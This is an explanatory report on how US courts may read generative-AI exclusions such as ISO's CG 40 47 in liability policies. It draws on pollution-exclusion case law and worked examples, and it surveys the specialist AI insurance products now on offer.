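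The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no leading case yet. By early December, no lawsuit over an AI exclusion had come to light. That isn't surprising, because ISO's forms took effect only in January and a liability claim can take years to reach a judge.

Insurers have already gone to court over losses involving AI, but they relied on other parts of the policy. Law360's *Insurer Disputes Coverage For BIPA Suits Over Food Phone Orders* (2024) reports that in July 2024 an insurer asked a federal court in Illinois to rule that it owed no cover for two class actions about restaurant phone orders. The claimants said that using voice AI to take the orders broke the state's biometric privacy law.

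In a larger dispute, a Delaware judge ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children (Insurance Journal, *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation*, 2026). The lawsuits described deliberate acts rather than accidents, so the CGL policies did not apply in the first place. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* that it is unclear why courts should treat intentionally designed software differently from any other intentionally designed product.

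Insurers could try the same argument against a business that chose to deploy a chatbot. The law firm Shumaker lists it in *The New AI Coverage Fight* as a way to avoid paying without an AI exclusion. The argument looks weak against the restaurant whose chatbot gave a false answer about peanuts, because the restaurant chose to use a chatbot but did not choose the false answer. Meta, by contrast, allegedly designed its platforms to produce the heavy use that harmed the children.

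### The rules courts start from

The business must first show that a claim falls within the basic cover, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. The California Supreme Court set out this order in *MacKinnon v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (2003). If the exclusion has an exception, the business must prove that the exception applies, as the same court held in *Aydin Corp. v. First State Insurance Co.* (1998). A California business that negotiates an exception for spelling correction, for example, might therefore have to prove that its AI only corrected spelling.

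If a clause has two reasonable meanings, courts generally adopt the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer chose the words. In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts applied this rule to a realty firm's dispute with its insurer over a copyright claim. The judge found that no reasonable policyholder would have thought the exclusion applied to copyright. The insurer had to defend the firm and pay its legal fees for the coverage dispute, according to Mondaq's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation*.

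The rule helps only if the meaning is in real doubt. The word "responses" in ISO's definition of generative AI may well be ambiguous. "Arising out of" is less likely to be, since insurers have used the phrase for decades and many state courts have already decided what it means. In *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*, a January 2026 decision about factory emissions, the Illinois Supreme Court repeated that it would "not strain to find an ambiguity where none exists".

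A policyholder can also argue that an exclusion makes the cover illusory by removing so much that the business paid for almost nothing. Policyholder Pulse says this argument may be especially strong for technology companies that build their business on AI. It adds that as AI spreads through marketing, logistics and customer service, a broad reading could eventually connect almost any claim to AI.

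The argument is weak today for most businesses with CG 40 47. The restaurant is still covered for wet floors, falling shelves and food poisoning, as long as AI played no part. In March 2025 a federal court in Georgia rejected a similar argument about a broad pollution exclusion, according to the law firm Taft's *Policyholder Concerns After Georgia Federal Court Takes Broad Reading of Pollution Exclusion*. A company that sells AI-written market reports would have a better case if its E&O policy contained Berkley's absolute exclusion, because the policy would then cover almost none of its work.

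The new exclusions may help policyholders in disputes over older policies. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered more, although insurers can reply that the new wording only clarifies the old.

### How close must the link be?

Courts usually read "arising out of" broadly and require a causal connection but not a direct one, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). State courts differ over how much of a connection is enough.

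In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), the Florida Supreme Court held that "arising out of" is broader than "caused by" and can mean "having a connection with", although a mere coincidence isn't enough. The Texas Supreme Court described a "but for" test in *Utica National Insurance v. American Indemnity* (2004), which is met if the injury would not have happened without the excluded thing. The South Carolina Supreme Court read the phrase much more narrowly in *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993), holding that it means "caused by" in a general liability exclusion.

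The table shows the likely result of applying each of the three tests to a restaurant whose policy includes CG 40 47. No court has decided such a case.

| What happened | Florida: some connection | Texas: "but for" | South Carolina: "caused by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot says a dish has no peanuts, and a customer has an allergic reaction | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| An AI-written staff rota leaves out the cleaner, and a customer slips on a wet floor | Probably excluded | Excluded if the cleaner would have mopped the floor | Probably covered |
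| A customer comes because of an AI-written advertisement and slips on a wet floor | Probably covered, as a coincidence | Open to argument | Covered |

Read literally, the "but for" test would exclude an ordinary fall, because the customer would not have been in the restaurant without the advertisement. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, perhaps by holding that the advertisement only brought the customer to the place where the accident happened.

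Taft reports that the federal court in Georgia also used a "but for" test and held that pollution need not be the sole cause of an injury. Shumaker expects insurers to take the same position on AI. It says businesses think about insurance in terms of the harm, such as a customer's injury, while insurers may increasingly ask whether AI contributed to it.

The two sides may first have to argue about which state's law applies, because the standard CGL form doesn't specify one. In the Meta dispute, for example, a Delaware court applied California law, according to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits*.

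### When a loss has two causes

Even where courts read "arising out of" broadly, a policyholder may still have coverage if a covered cause also contributed to the loss. The best-known example is *State Farm v. Partridge*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1973. Wayne Partridge had filed down the trigger mechanism of a pistol so that it fired at a light touch. While he was driving off-road, his vehicle hit a bump and the pistol went off, injuring a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The court held that the policy still covered the injury, because filing down the trigger was negligent whether or not anyone was driving.

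Texas courts are less generous to policyholders. Under *Utica*, the insurer must pay if the covered and excluded causes would each have produced the injury independently. If the injury happened only because the two combined, the exclusion applies.

When a loss has several causes, the Washington Supreme Court looks for the one that set the others in motion. In *Xia v. ProBuilders* (2017), a builder installed a water heater badly in a new house, and carbon monoxide leaked and poisoned the owner. The court agreed that the gas was a pollutant under the policy, but held that the first cause was the bad installation, which the policy covered. The insurer therefore had a duty to defend the builder. An AI exclusion could raise the same issue if a contractor's careless instructions led an AI tool to produce a wrong figure.

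Insurers can write exclusions that address mixed causes directly. Some pollution exclusions, for example, apply to injury that "would not have occurred in whole or in part but for" the pollution. ISO's AI exclusions use only "arising out of", so a policyholder could argue that the drafters knew how to address mixed causes and chose not to. In the Georgia case, a typing error had removed most of the "but for" wording from one policy, and the court still found no ambiguity. But that decision doesn't settle how a court would treat ISO's exclusions, which never included the wording in the first place.

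### Lessons from the pollution exclusion

The pollution exclusion is the most useful precedent because it also attaches "arising out of" to a very broad definition. Insurers added the first version to CGL policies in 1970, with an exception for "sudden and accidental" releases. Courts then disagreed for years about what "sudden" meant. In 1985 insurers removed the exception and defined a pollutant as any "irritant or contaminant", including smoke, fumes and chemicals, a definition that could cover almost any substance.

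Some courts applied the new wording literally. The Florida Supreme Court held in 1998 that it excluded injuries to bystanders accidentally sprayed with insecticide, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 1999 that it excluded lead poisoning from a landlord's flaking paint. The law firm Anderson Kill lists cement dust, bat guano and pepper spray among the substances to which courts have applied the exclusion. These courts reasoned that the policy defined "pollutants" clearly, so they had no reason to consider what concerns had led insurers to write the exclusion.

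Other courts limited the exclusion to what people ordinarily call pollution. In *MacKinnon*, a landlord had hired a pest control company to kill wasps at an apartment building, and a tenant died, allegedly from the pesticide. The California Supreme Court held that the landlord's CGL policy covered the claim. It pointed out that a literal reading would exclude even an allergic reaction to iodine dabbed on a cut. The court also searched news databases for sentences using "discharge" as a verb together with "pesticide". Only two of the 246 results used "discharge" for ordinary spraying, and both were about insurance or law.

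The Illinois Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion in *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997). Six office workers sued the owners of their building after a faulty furnace leaked carbon monoxide. The court accepted that the exclusion was specific on its face, but found it far too broad when applied to cases unrelated to pollution in the ordinary sense. It relied on the history of the clause, which insurers had written to avoid the enormous cost of environmental lawsuits. Justice Heiple dissented, accusing the majority of overriding the clear language of the contract (Illinois Supreme Court, 1997).

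By 2003 the narrower reading had more support. The California Supreme Court cited decisions from ten state high courts for it and five for the literal reading. Pennsylvania's court appeared in both groups because it had decided two cases differently. Wisconsin's court had also been inconsistent. Two years before the lead paint case, it had refused to apply the exclusion to stale air in an office building.

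Even the narrower reading has limits. In *Griffith Foods*, residents of Willowbrook, Illinois, said that a plant that sterilised medical equipment had released ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, for more than 35 years and given some of them cancer. The plant's owners argued that the emissions were not pollution because the plant had a state permit. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to add an exception that the policy did not contain. *Emissions Permits May Not Override Pollution Exclusions* (Friedman and Penny, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also rejected the permit argument in early 2026.

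### Would the same reasoning apply to AI?

Policyholders can argue for a narrow reading because generative AI, like chemicals, is becoming part of so many ordinary activities that a literal exclusion could remove cover for routine accidents. Jones Day expects some insurers to use broad language to deny traditional claims where AI use was only incidental. A court that followed *MacKinnon* might hold that a business buying general liability insurance reasonably expects cover for ordinary carelessness, and that a brief reference to AI does not clearly remove that cover.

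The purpose of the clause may also help policyholders. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that generative AI would introduce exposures "that were never contemplated before". A contractor could therefore argue that the exclusion is meant for new kinds of loss, such as one faulty model injuring people at hundreds of businesses, and does not apply to mistakes that builders already made before chatbots, such as ordering the wrong amount of steel.

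Premiums could also matter. In *MacKinnon*, the court noted that the insurers had produced no evidence that premiums fell when they supposedly removed so much cover. A business that paid the same premium before and after its insurer added CG 40 47 could make the same point.

Insurers have a strong reply based on the policy wording. Courts could fall back on the everyday meaning of "pollution", which is much narrower than "any irritant or contaminant", but "generative artificial intelligence" has no narrower everyday meaning that would leave out ChatGPT. The pollution exclusion also requires a "discharge, dispersal, release or escape", and the California court relied partly on the ordinary sense of those words. ISO's AI exclusions link the technology to the injury only through the phrase "arising out of".

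The history is also less helpful to policyholders. The pollution exclusion followed environmental disasters and new clean-up laws, which suggested that insurers wanted to avoid a particular kind of loss. The generative AI exclusions have no equivalent history. Lam's remark about new exposures is consistent with a narrow purpose, but an insurer could equally argue that the drafters didn't know what those exposures would be and therefore excluded everything. The court in *Griffith Foods* also pointed out that businesses could buy separate pollution insurance. As AI insurance becomes more common, insurers will be able to say the same about AI.

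The pollution cases therefore seem most useful to a business whose AI played a minor part in a familiar kind of accident. They help much less when the AI's words or figures directly caused the harm. *Griffith Foods* also makes it unlikely that a court would create an exception for AI output that an employee had reviewed, because ISO's forms do not contain one.

### A contractor, an AI estimate and a bad weld

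Suppose a contractor uses an AI tool to estimate the materials for a warehouse. The estimate lists a lighter steel beam than the job needs, and the contractor orders it. A welder then makes a bad weld. The beam falls and injures a delivery driver, who sues for $600,000 and blames both the AI estimate and the weld. The contractor's CGL policy has a $1 million limit and includes CG 40 47.

The insurer first has to decide whether to defend the lawsuit. In Illinois, a court would compare the complaint with the policy and require a defence if the alleged facts fall even potentially within the cover (Illinois Supreme Court). The weld alone, which has nothing to do with AI, might have caused the driver's injuries. In most states, the insurer would have to defend the whole lawsuit because of that possibility, including the part about the estimate.

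That is likely even under a broad reading of "arising out of". The insurer would have its best chance of refusing if a driver alleged that the beam fell only because the two mistakes combined, since the exclusion would then apply under the Texas rule. But a driver's lawyer would have little reason to write the complaint that way, because it is safer to allege that either mistake alone was enough.

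An insurer in this position will often defend the contractor but reserve the right to refuse to pay later, as the insurer did in *Koloms*. This can create a conflict, because the contractor would prefer the evidence to point to the weld, while the insurer would save money if it pointed to the estimate. In California, such a conflict can entitle the policyholder to choose an independent lawyer at the insurer's expense.

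Engineers would then have to work out why the beam fell. The next table compares two readings of "arising out of". Under the broad reading, used with the Texas rule for combined causes, the exclusion applies if the injury would not have happened without the AI's mistake. Under the narrow reading, it applies only if the AI's mistake was the main cause.

| What the engineers find | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
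|---|---|---|
| The weld would have failed with any beam, and the lighter beam made no difference | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |
| The beam was too light, and the weld made no difference | Excluded | Excluded |
| The beam fell only because it was too light and the weld was bad | Excluded | Insurer pays if the weld was the main cause |
| Either mistake alone would have brought the beam down | Insurer probably pays | Insurer probably pays |

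The court's reading matters most in the third case. If the driver wins the full $600,000, a contractor in a state that reads the phrase broadly owes all of it, although the insurer may have paid for the defence. Under *Partridge*, a contractor in California could argue that the bad weld was negligent regardless of what the AI did, so the insurer should pay.

A court normally has to wait until the driver's lawsuit is over to decide whether the insurer must pay. In *Koloms*, the Illinois appeals court reversed a ruling on payment as premature because nobody had yet found the building's owners liable. Even a verdict may not resolve the insurance question, because a jury can find the contractor negligent without saying whether it blamed the estimate or the weld, unless the judge asks it to answer that separately.

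Most lawsuits settle before a verdict. The insurer might offer $300,000 towards a $500,000 settlement, reasoning that it has a fair chance of proving the exclusion applies. The contractor would then have to pay the remaining $200,000 or risk a trial. Fighting the insurer in court can take years. The landlord in *MacKinnon* settled with the tenant's parents for $10,000 after the insurer stopped paying for the defence in 1998, and did not win against the insurer in the California Supreme Court until 2003.

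### Proving that AI produced a document

The contractor's estimate may look the same whether a person or an AI tool produced it. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, so missing records of how the estimate was produced usually help the contractor.

The most useful evidence would be the tool's record of the employee's prompts and its responses. The insurer could also look at earlier versions of the file, subscription invoices and emails, or question the employee under oath. AI-text detectors would probably be of little use on a list of beam sizes and quantities. Shumaker advises businesses to find out which logs exist and what their AI suppliers must preserve after an incident. A business that deletes its logs once a claim is likely could face penalties in court, and the standard CGL policy requires it to cooperate with the insurer's investigation.

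Courts have begun to consider whether people can keep their exchanges with AI tools confidential. Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights May 2026* (2026) cites two February 2026 rulings, *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, both involving people who used AI in connection with a legal dispute. A contractor would have a weaker claim to confidentiality for an estimate made with AI in the ordinary course of a building job.

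Proof that an employee used AI is not enough. The employee might have typed a span of 4 metres instead of 6, and the tool might have sized the beam correctly for the span it was given. Under a "but for" test, the insurer would have to show that the employee would not have made the same mistake with a calculator. Or the employee might have miscopied a correct size from the tool. In both cases, the contractor could argue that the injury arose from a clerical error.

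The task is harder if somebody else used the AI. If a steel supplier chose the beam with its own AI software, the contractor may have no records, and the insurer would have to get them from the supplier, which has no duty to cooperate.

### When the complaint never mentions AI

The injured driver may not know that AI was involved, and the complaint might say only that the contractor "negligently estimated" the steel. The exclusion does not apply to a complaint worded that way, so the insurer would normally have to begin defending the case. According to Husch Blackwell, the court in the Meta dispute said that under California law the duty to defend depends on the facts alleged, not on speculation about future claims. That principle helped Meta's insurers, but it would make it hard for an insurer to refuse a defence merely because it suspects that a contractor used AI.

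An insurer that discovers the AI estimate may try to introduce the evidence itself, but states differ on whether it can. In *Monroe Guaranty v. BITCO* (2022), the Texas Supreme Court allowed outside evidence to fill a gap in a complaint, but only if it conclusively settles the coverage question and does not overlap with the question of who is liable. An invoice could show that the contractor had an AI tool without touching on liability. Evidence that the tool's mistake brought down the beam would overlap with liability, because the driver has to prove the same thing.

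The insurer might therefore defend the case for months, then withdraw after finding the logs. Similarly, the insurer in *MacKinnon* hired a lawyer for the landlord in November 1997, announced the following June that the pollution exclusion applied, and stopped defending the landlord in July. A business can thus lose funding for its lawyer mid-lawsuit, though an insurer that defends for a long time without reserving its rights may be unable to rely on the exclusion.

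Claimants' lawyers may also learn to leave AI out of their claims. A driver with a $600,000 claim against a small contractor usually depends on the contractor's insurer to pay it, so a lawyer who knows that the policy contains CG 40 47 has reason to focus on the weld instead.

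## What insurance can a business still buy for AI losses?

A business can still insure against many AI losses. Cover may come from an existing policy that doesn't mention AI, a policy amended to cover AI, or a separate AI policy. AI-related injuries and property damage, which CG 40 47 excludes from a general liability policy, are among the hardest losses to cover again because few of the new products clearly pay for them.

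### Existing policies that don't mention AI

Policies without an AI exclusion may still pay for AI losses, according to Timothy Zeilman of HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, who was interviewed for *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs*. The law firm Hunton, whose insurance lawyers represent policyholders, argues that established types of insurance apply to familiar harms whatever caused them. On this view, an injury to a customer by a shop's robot would lead to an ordinary commercial general liability (CGL) claim.

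Hunton also warns that AI policies can create new coverage gaps. For example, a CGL insurer might argue that a claim belongs under the business's new AI policy, while the AI insurer argues that an ordinary human mistake caused the loss.

*Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, the white paper by Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo, makes the main case against relying on existing policies. According to Risk & Insurance, it found that standard policies leave out hallucinations, algorithmic bias and model drift, in which a model gets worse as conditions change. Reinsurance News reports that the paper describes cyber, technology E&O, product liability and general liability policies as not designed for the ways AI systems fail.

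Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model, the economy changes, and the model starts approving people who can't repay. The lender's cyber policy probably won't pay, because such policies usually require a security incident or data breach, and a wrong answer is neither, as Ropes & Gray explain. Product liability insurance generally pays for injury and property damage, but the lender has only lost money. The supplier's technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy might pay if the supplier was negligent, but a model can make mistakes even when the supplier built it carefully.

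AI suppliers' contracts leave most of the liability with the customer, according to a Gallagher Re finding cited by CSIS. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms as an example. These cap OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a shop that paid $3,000 could normally recover no more than that. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to protect customers against intellectual property claims.

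Testudo sells AI liability insurance, and Gallagher Re helped it find the insurers behind its product, according to an announcement by Atrium, one of those insurers. Both companies therefore have an interest in these findings. The gaps are still plausible, since Ropes & Gray describes the same problem with cyber policies. They matter most to businesses whose AI could cause purely financial losses. A roofing company worried about injuries may already have the cover it needs if its CGL policy has no AI exclusion.

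In a Gallagher Re survey, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses (*Gallagher Re*). It may have partly covered the rest. The share of businesses that had a loss may be different, because a single broker may have hundreds of clients.

### Existing policies amended to cover AI

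Some British insurers are replacing silent cover with wording that expressly covers AI, while US insurers still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CFC, a London-based specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, CSIS reports.

AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, introduced a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024. According to CSIS, it covers data poisoning (deliberate corruption of a model's training data), infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it doesn't cover a restaurant that uses ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check the training data and testing of a customer's own model, but not those of a model the customer rents.

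In November 2025, Counterpart, a Los Angeles company that insures small businesses, expanded the AI cover in its professional liability and allied health policies and added a technology E&O section (O'Donnell, 2025, *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products*). This cover is more useful to a consultant who might give bad advice than to a builder who might be liable for a roof collapse.

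HSB offers the amendment most relevant to CG 40 47. Its AI liability insurance, announced in March 2026, pays when someone sues a small or medium-sized business over bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury caused by the business's use of AI. Other insurers add this coverage to their own business policies, so a business can buy it only if its insurer has partnered with HSB.

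One of HSB's examples fits the ISO exclusion well. An appliance shop's employee asks a chatbot how to install a dishwasher, the instructions are wrong, and the resulting leak ruins the customer's floor. On its product page, HSB also describes an AI cleaning robot that hits a customer and an AI-enabled system that sets off a sprinkler. These examples fit less well because neither system necessarily creates text, images or similar content, so a CGL policy with CG 40 47 might still cover both accidents. HSB's cover may therefore be more useful to a business whose insurer has excluded all AI.

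For copyright claims, HSB may cover more than the original CGL policy did. Coverage B covers copyright infringement only in the business's own advertisement, while HSB's example involves AI-written text and images in routine messages to customers.

### How does a performance guarantee differ from liability cover?

Munich Re has insured AI since 2018 under the name aiSure, which now includes three types of cover. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes one for AI suppliers that guarantee their product's performance, one for companies that lose money when their own AI makes mistakes, and one for legal liabilities such as discrimination and copyright infringement.

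The first of these works much like a warranty. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its model will catch 98% of an online shop's fraudulent orders. The shop receives 10,000 fraudulent orders a year and loses $100 on each one the model misses. At 98%, the model would miss 200, but this year it catches only 95% and misses 500. If the contract requires the supplier to pay for the extra 300, the supplier owes the shop $30,000, and Munich Re reimburses the supplier. The shop doesn't have to sue or prove that anyone was careless, because the payment depends on the measured catch rate.

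A guarantee of this kind would not help the restaurant whose chatbot gave a false answer about peanuts. Suppose the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a year and gets 100 wrong, so it is 99.8% accurate. A guarantee of 99% accuracy would pay nothing, even if one of those mistakes put a customer in hospital. The restaurant needs liability cover for that. However, a policy that pays only when outsiders sue would not reimburse the online shop for its own fraud losses.

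Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, small errors that add up to a large loss. The insurance can also back a guarantee that allows no errors. In an example from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a supplier guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re pays for any it misses.

Before offering cover, Munich Re examines how the customer built, monitors and updates the model, and whether the training data were representative. It then uses records of past performance to estimate how often the model will fall short, and sets the premium accordingly. A lender with two years of loan decisions can supply such records, but a florist who uses ChatGPT to write advertisements probably can't.

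One aiSure customer is MKIII, which sells a loan-decision model to credit unions. Its policy covers losses from prediction errors, changes in the data and shifts in borrowers' behaviour, which is close to what the lender with the failing credit model needed.

Other insurers also sell aiSure cover. Mosaic, an insurer in Bermuda, began offering it to AI suppliers in February 2026, with limits of up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). According to The Royal Gazette, it pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, but not after a cyberattack or an outage. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes it as an addition to cyber and technology E&O policies, which still cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

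### Separate AI liability policies

Armilla, a Toronto company, writes AI policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. It began with a performance warranty and in 2025 added cover for claims by others, developed with the insurer Chaucer (Insurance Journal (2025)). Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists six kinds of loss:

- financial loss to others from AI errors
- claims over outputs, such as defamation
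- mistakes by AI agents
- privacy leaks that don't involve a security breach
- damage to other people's property
- investigations and fines under AI laws

Developers and users of AI can both buy the policy, after Armilla's underwriters do a technical review of each system. The limit is $25 million in total and $5 million per model, so a retailer with one chatbot can insure it for no more than $5 million.

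Some of Armilla's liability cover seems to depend on measured performance. In one of its examples, a purchasing agent falls below an agreed level of order accuracy and buys from the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims. The property damage section covers harm caused by an "underperforming" system. A buyer would need to know whether a single bad error counts as underperformance if the system is accurate overall.

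Testudo's policy pays legal costs and damages from claims over AI-generated outputs. It is aimed at medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. In an interview before the launch, Testudo said its cover matched the ISO exclusion and included bodily injury, defamation and privacy claims, according to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*. Testudo assesses customers from the outside and sets prices using its database of AI lawsuits. It planned to offer up to $10 million per customer, but Atrium's later announcement gives a limit of $9.25 million.

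The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in San Francisco, offers up to $50 million per customer and insures the voice AI company ElevenLabs, according to CSIS. It combines liability insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI agents need something similar to car crash tests, which independent bodies run rather than Toyota. AIUC is independent of the developers it audits, but it has a financial interest in the results because it also sells insurance. That interest may make it stricter if lax audits lead to expensive claims, but it also gains customers when companies pass.

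More companies are offering insurance for AI losses. In May 2026, the insurer Corgi launched cover for AI systems that malfunction, act unpredictably or produce biased results (Insurance Journal's *Tech Update*, 2026). PYMNTS also names Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the companies in this market.

The product pages are much clearer about what the policies cover than about what they exclude. Armilla says coverage depends on the wording of the issued policy, and HSB refers customers to its coverage form. The exclusions matter especially for Armilla's policy, which the company called "all-risks" in January 2026 (Armilla (2026)), because an all-risks policy normally covers everything it doesn't exclude.

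### Which products pay for injuries and property damage?

The table compares the products with the two kinds of loss that CG 40 47 removes from Coverage A.

| Product | Highest published limit | Bodily injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Yes | Yes, if it matches the ISO exclusion as the company said |
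| Armilla | $25 million, or $5 million per model | Not listed | Yes |
| aiSure | 15 million (euros or dollars) through Mosaic | Possibly, by negotiation | Possibly, by negotiation |
| AIUC | $50 million | Not known | Not known |
| CFC | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| AXA XL's cyber endorsement | Not known | Not listed | Not listed |

It is unclear whether Armilla's policy covers bodily injury. Armilla said in January that the policy now included "traditional General Liability coverages", which would normally mean both bodily injury and property damage, but its lists of covered losses mention only property damage. The insurance broker Founder Shield lists bodily injury caused by generative AI among the losses it can insure.

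For small firms, HSB's cover seems to match CG 40 47 most closely, but the limit may be low. Jones reports in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* that the insurers that sell it can approve limits up to $100,000 on their own authority. Higher limits presumably need HSB's agreement. Suppose the restaurant's allergic customer wins $400,000. A CGL policy with a $1 million limit and no AI exclusion would pay all of it. With CG 40 47 and $100,000 of HSB cover, the restaurant would have to pay the remaining $300,000 itself.

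Timing can also leave a gap, because Testudo's policy is claims-made and most CGL policies are occurrence policies. Suppose a restaurant chain has CG 40 47 on its CGL policy, buys a claims-made AI policy for 2027 and then drops it. A customer falls ill in 2027 and sues in 2029. The 2027 CGL policy excludes the claim and the AI policy has expired, so neither pays unless the chain bought extra time to report claims.

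### Does any admitted product fill the gap?

Trades Coverage found no *standalone* product *for contractors* from an admitted (state-licensed) insurer to replace the coverage that AI exclusions remove. In an August 2026 article based on that research, Rosanes stated the finding more broadly in a subheading, as "no admitted product to replace the coverage."

HSB's insurance is an addition to another policy, so it doesn't contradict the narrower finding, but it does cast doubt on the subheading. HSB said in March that the cover was awaiting approval by insurance regulators, which suggests that it was meant for the admitted market. Jones lists it as available in every state, but that listing appeared soon after the launch, so it may describe where HSB intended to sell the cover. Public state filings would show which states have approved it.

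Many contractors might be unable to buy HSB's product even if it were approved everywhere. Zeilman told Snape that HSB would ideally work with insurers that exclude AI and then want to restore the cover. A contractor's insurer could attach CG 40 47 and sell HSB's product alongside it, or attach the exclusion and offer no replacement.

The main separate policies are outside the admitted market, so their customers lack guaranty fund protection. Armilla sells only through surplus lines brokers, and Testudo also relies on insurers at Lloyd's. For a small builder, qualifying for coverage is a bigger obstacle, because Testudo is looking for larger customers and Armilla reviews each AI system before insuring it.

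Contractors are also using AI more. The software company ServiceTitan surveyed over 1,000 industry leaders, and 38% of contractors reported a measurable business effect from AI, up from 17% in 2025. Rosanes reports that the most common use was estimating costs.

### Limits, prices and demand

CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI insurance at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which matches Armilla's and AIUC's figures. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that separate AI policies offer $2 million to $50 million of cover, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These figures don't show whether AI insurance is expensive, because the lowest premium may be for a small firm's $2 million policy and the highest for a bank's $50 million policy.

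Testudo's limit suggests that insurers are cautious. Atrium, QBE and Apollo together provide $9.25 million, an average of about $3 million each. QBE has also capped payments for one kind of AI crime in its own cyber policies. QBE seems willing to insure AI losses when it can assess them separately and limit the amount.

In a Geneva Association survey reported by CSIS, more than 90% of respondents saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers suggest strong demand, but respondents were not committing to buy. A firm that spends $8,000 a year on insurance might still decline when quoted an extra $800.

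Neil Kessler, chief executive of the wholesale insurance broker CRC Specialty, is more doubtful. He said in October 2026 that businesses recognise their exposure to AI, but that it may take real losses before they buy cover (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). The harder conversation is about what a loss could cost and whether the insurance budget has money for cover. Kessler's view is somewhat more credible because a broker would benefit from saying that demand is strong. It also fits the small number of AI claims so far.

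Exclusions could lead more businesses to buy separate AI cover. A restaurant whose commercial general liability policy doesn't mention AI may see little reason to pay for cover it might already have. If the insurer adds CG 40 47, the generative AI exclusion, the restaurant has a clear reason to buy that cover, provided it notices the endorsement.

### How much insurance can an AI developer buy?

Very large AI risks are harder to insure. According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, five times as much. By comparison, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property damage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide AI models.

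OpenAI may have been able to buy more than the reported $300 million of cover but decided that it cost too much. The comparison with Anthropic's settlement is also imperfect, because OpenAI's policy might not cover a copyright claim of that kind. Still, Kalinich's comment suggests that the shortage is real, and $300 million is small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims that AI developers face.

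OpenAI's cover is six times the highest limit CSIS gives for specialist AI policies. Several insurers probably shared it, as they often do with large risks, so a big company that uses AI might be able to combine policies in the same way. A small business is unlikely to need that much cover or to have a broker who can arrange it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for future claims and buy reinsurance for some of the risk, but the owner still bears the rest. If OpenAI put $500 million into a captive without reinsurance and lost a $2 billion lawsuit, it would have to find the other $1.5 billion itself.

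## What should a business check in its policies?

Recamara reported that brokers urged businesses in October 2026 to check whether their insurance still covers AI risks. Nobody knows how many policies contain an AI exclusion, but a business can read its own to check.

Some other warnings went further than the evidence. For *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI risks. In the article, Hinton claims only that many companies have lost cover, and no published count of policies supports either "many" or the title's "most". In 2025, Big "I" quoted a prediction that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, but the following April the broker Gallagher saw only a few starting to use them.

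### RAND's study of silent policies

Most insurers neither exclude AI nor expressly cover it, according to *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, the September 2026 study behind the think-tank warning that Rosanes reported. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation read insurers' filings with state regulators, databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state laws. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that the remaining insurers either exclude AI or expressly cover it.

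RAND identified the silent group by elimination, and an insurer can belong to different groups for different types of insurance. A customer therefore can't tell what its policy covers from the insurer's name.

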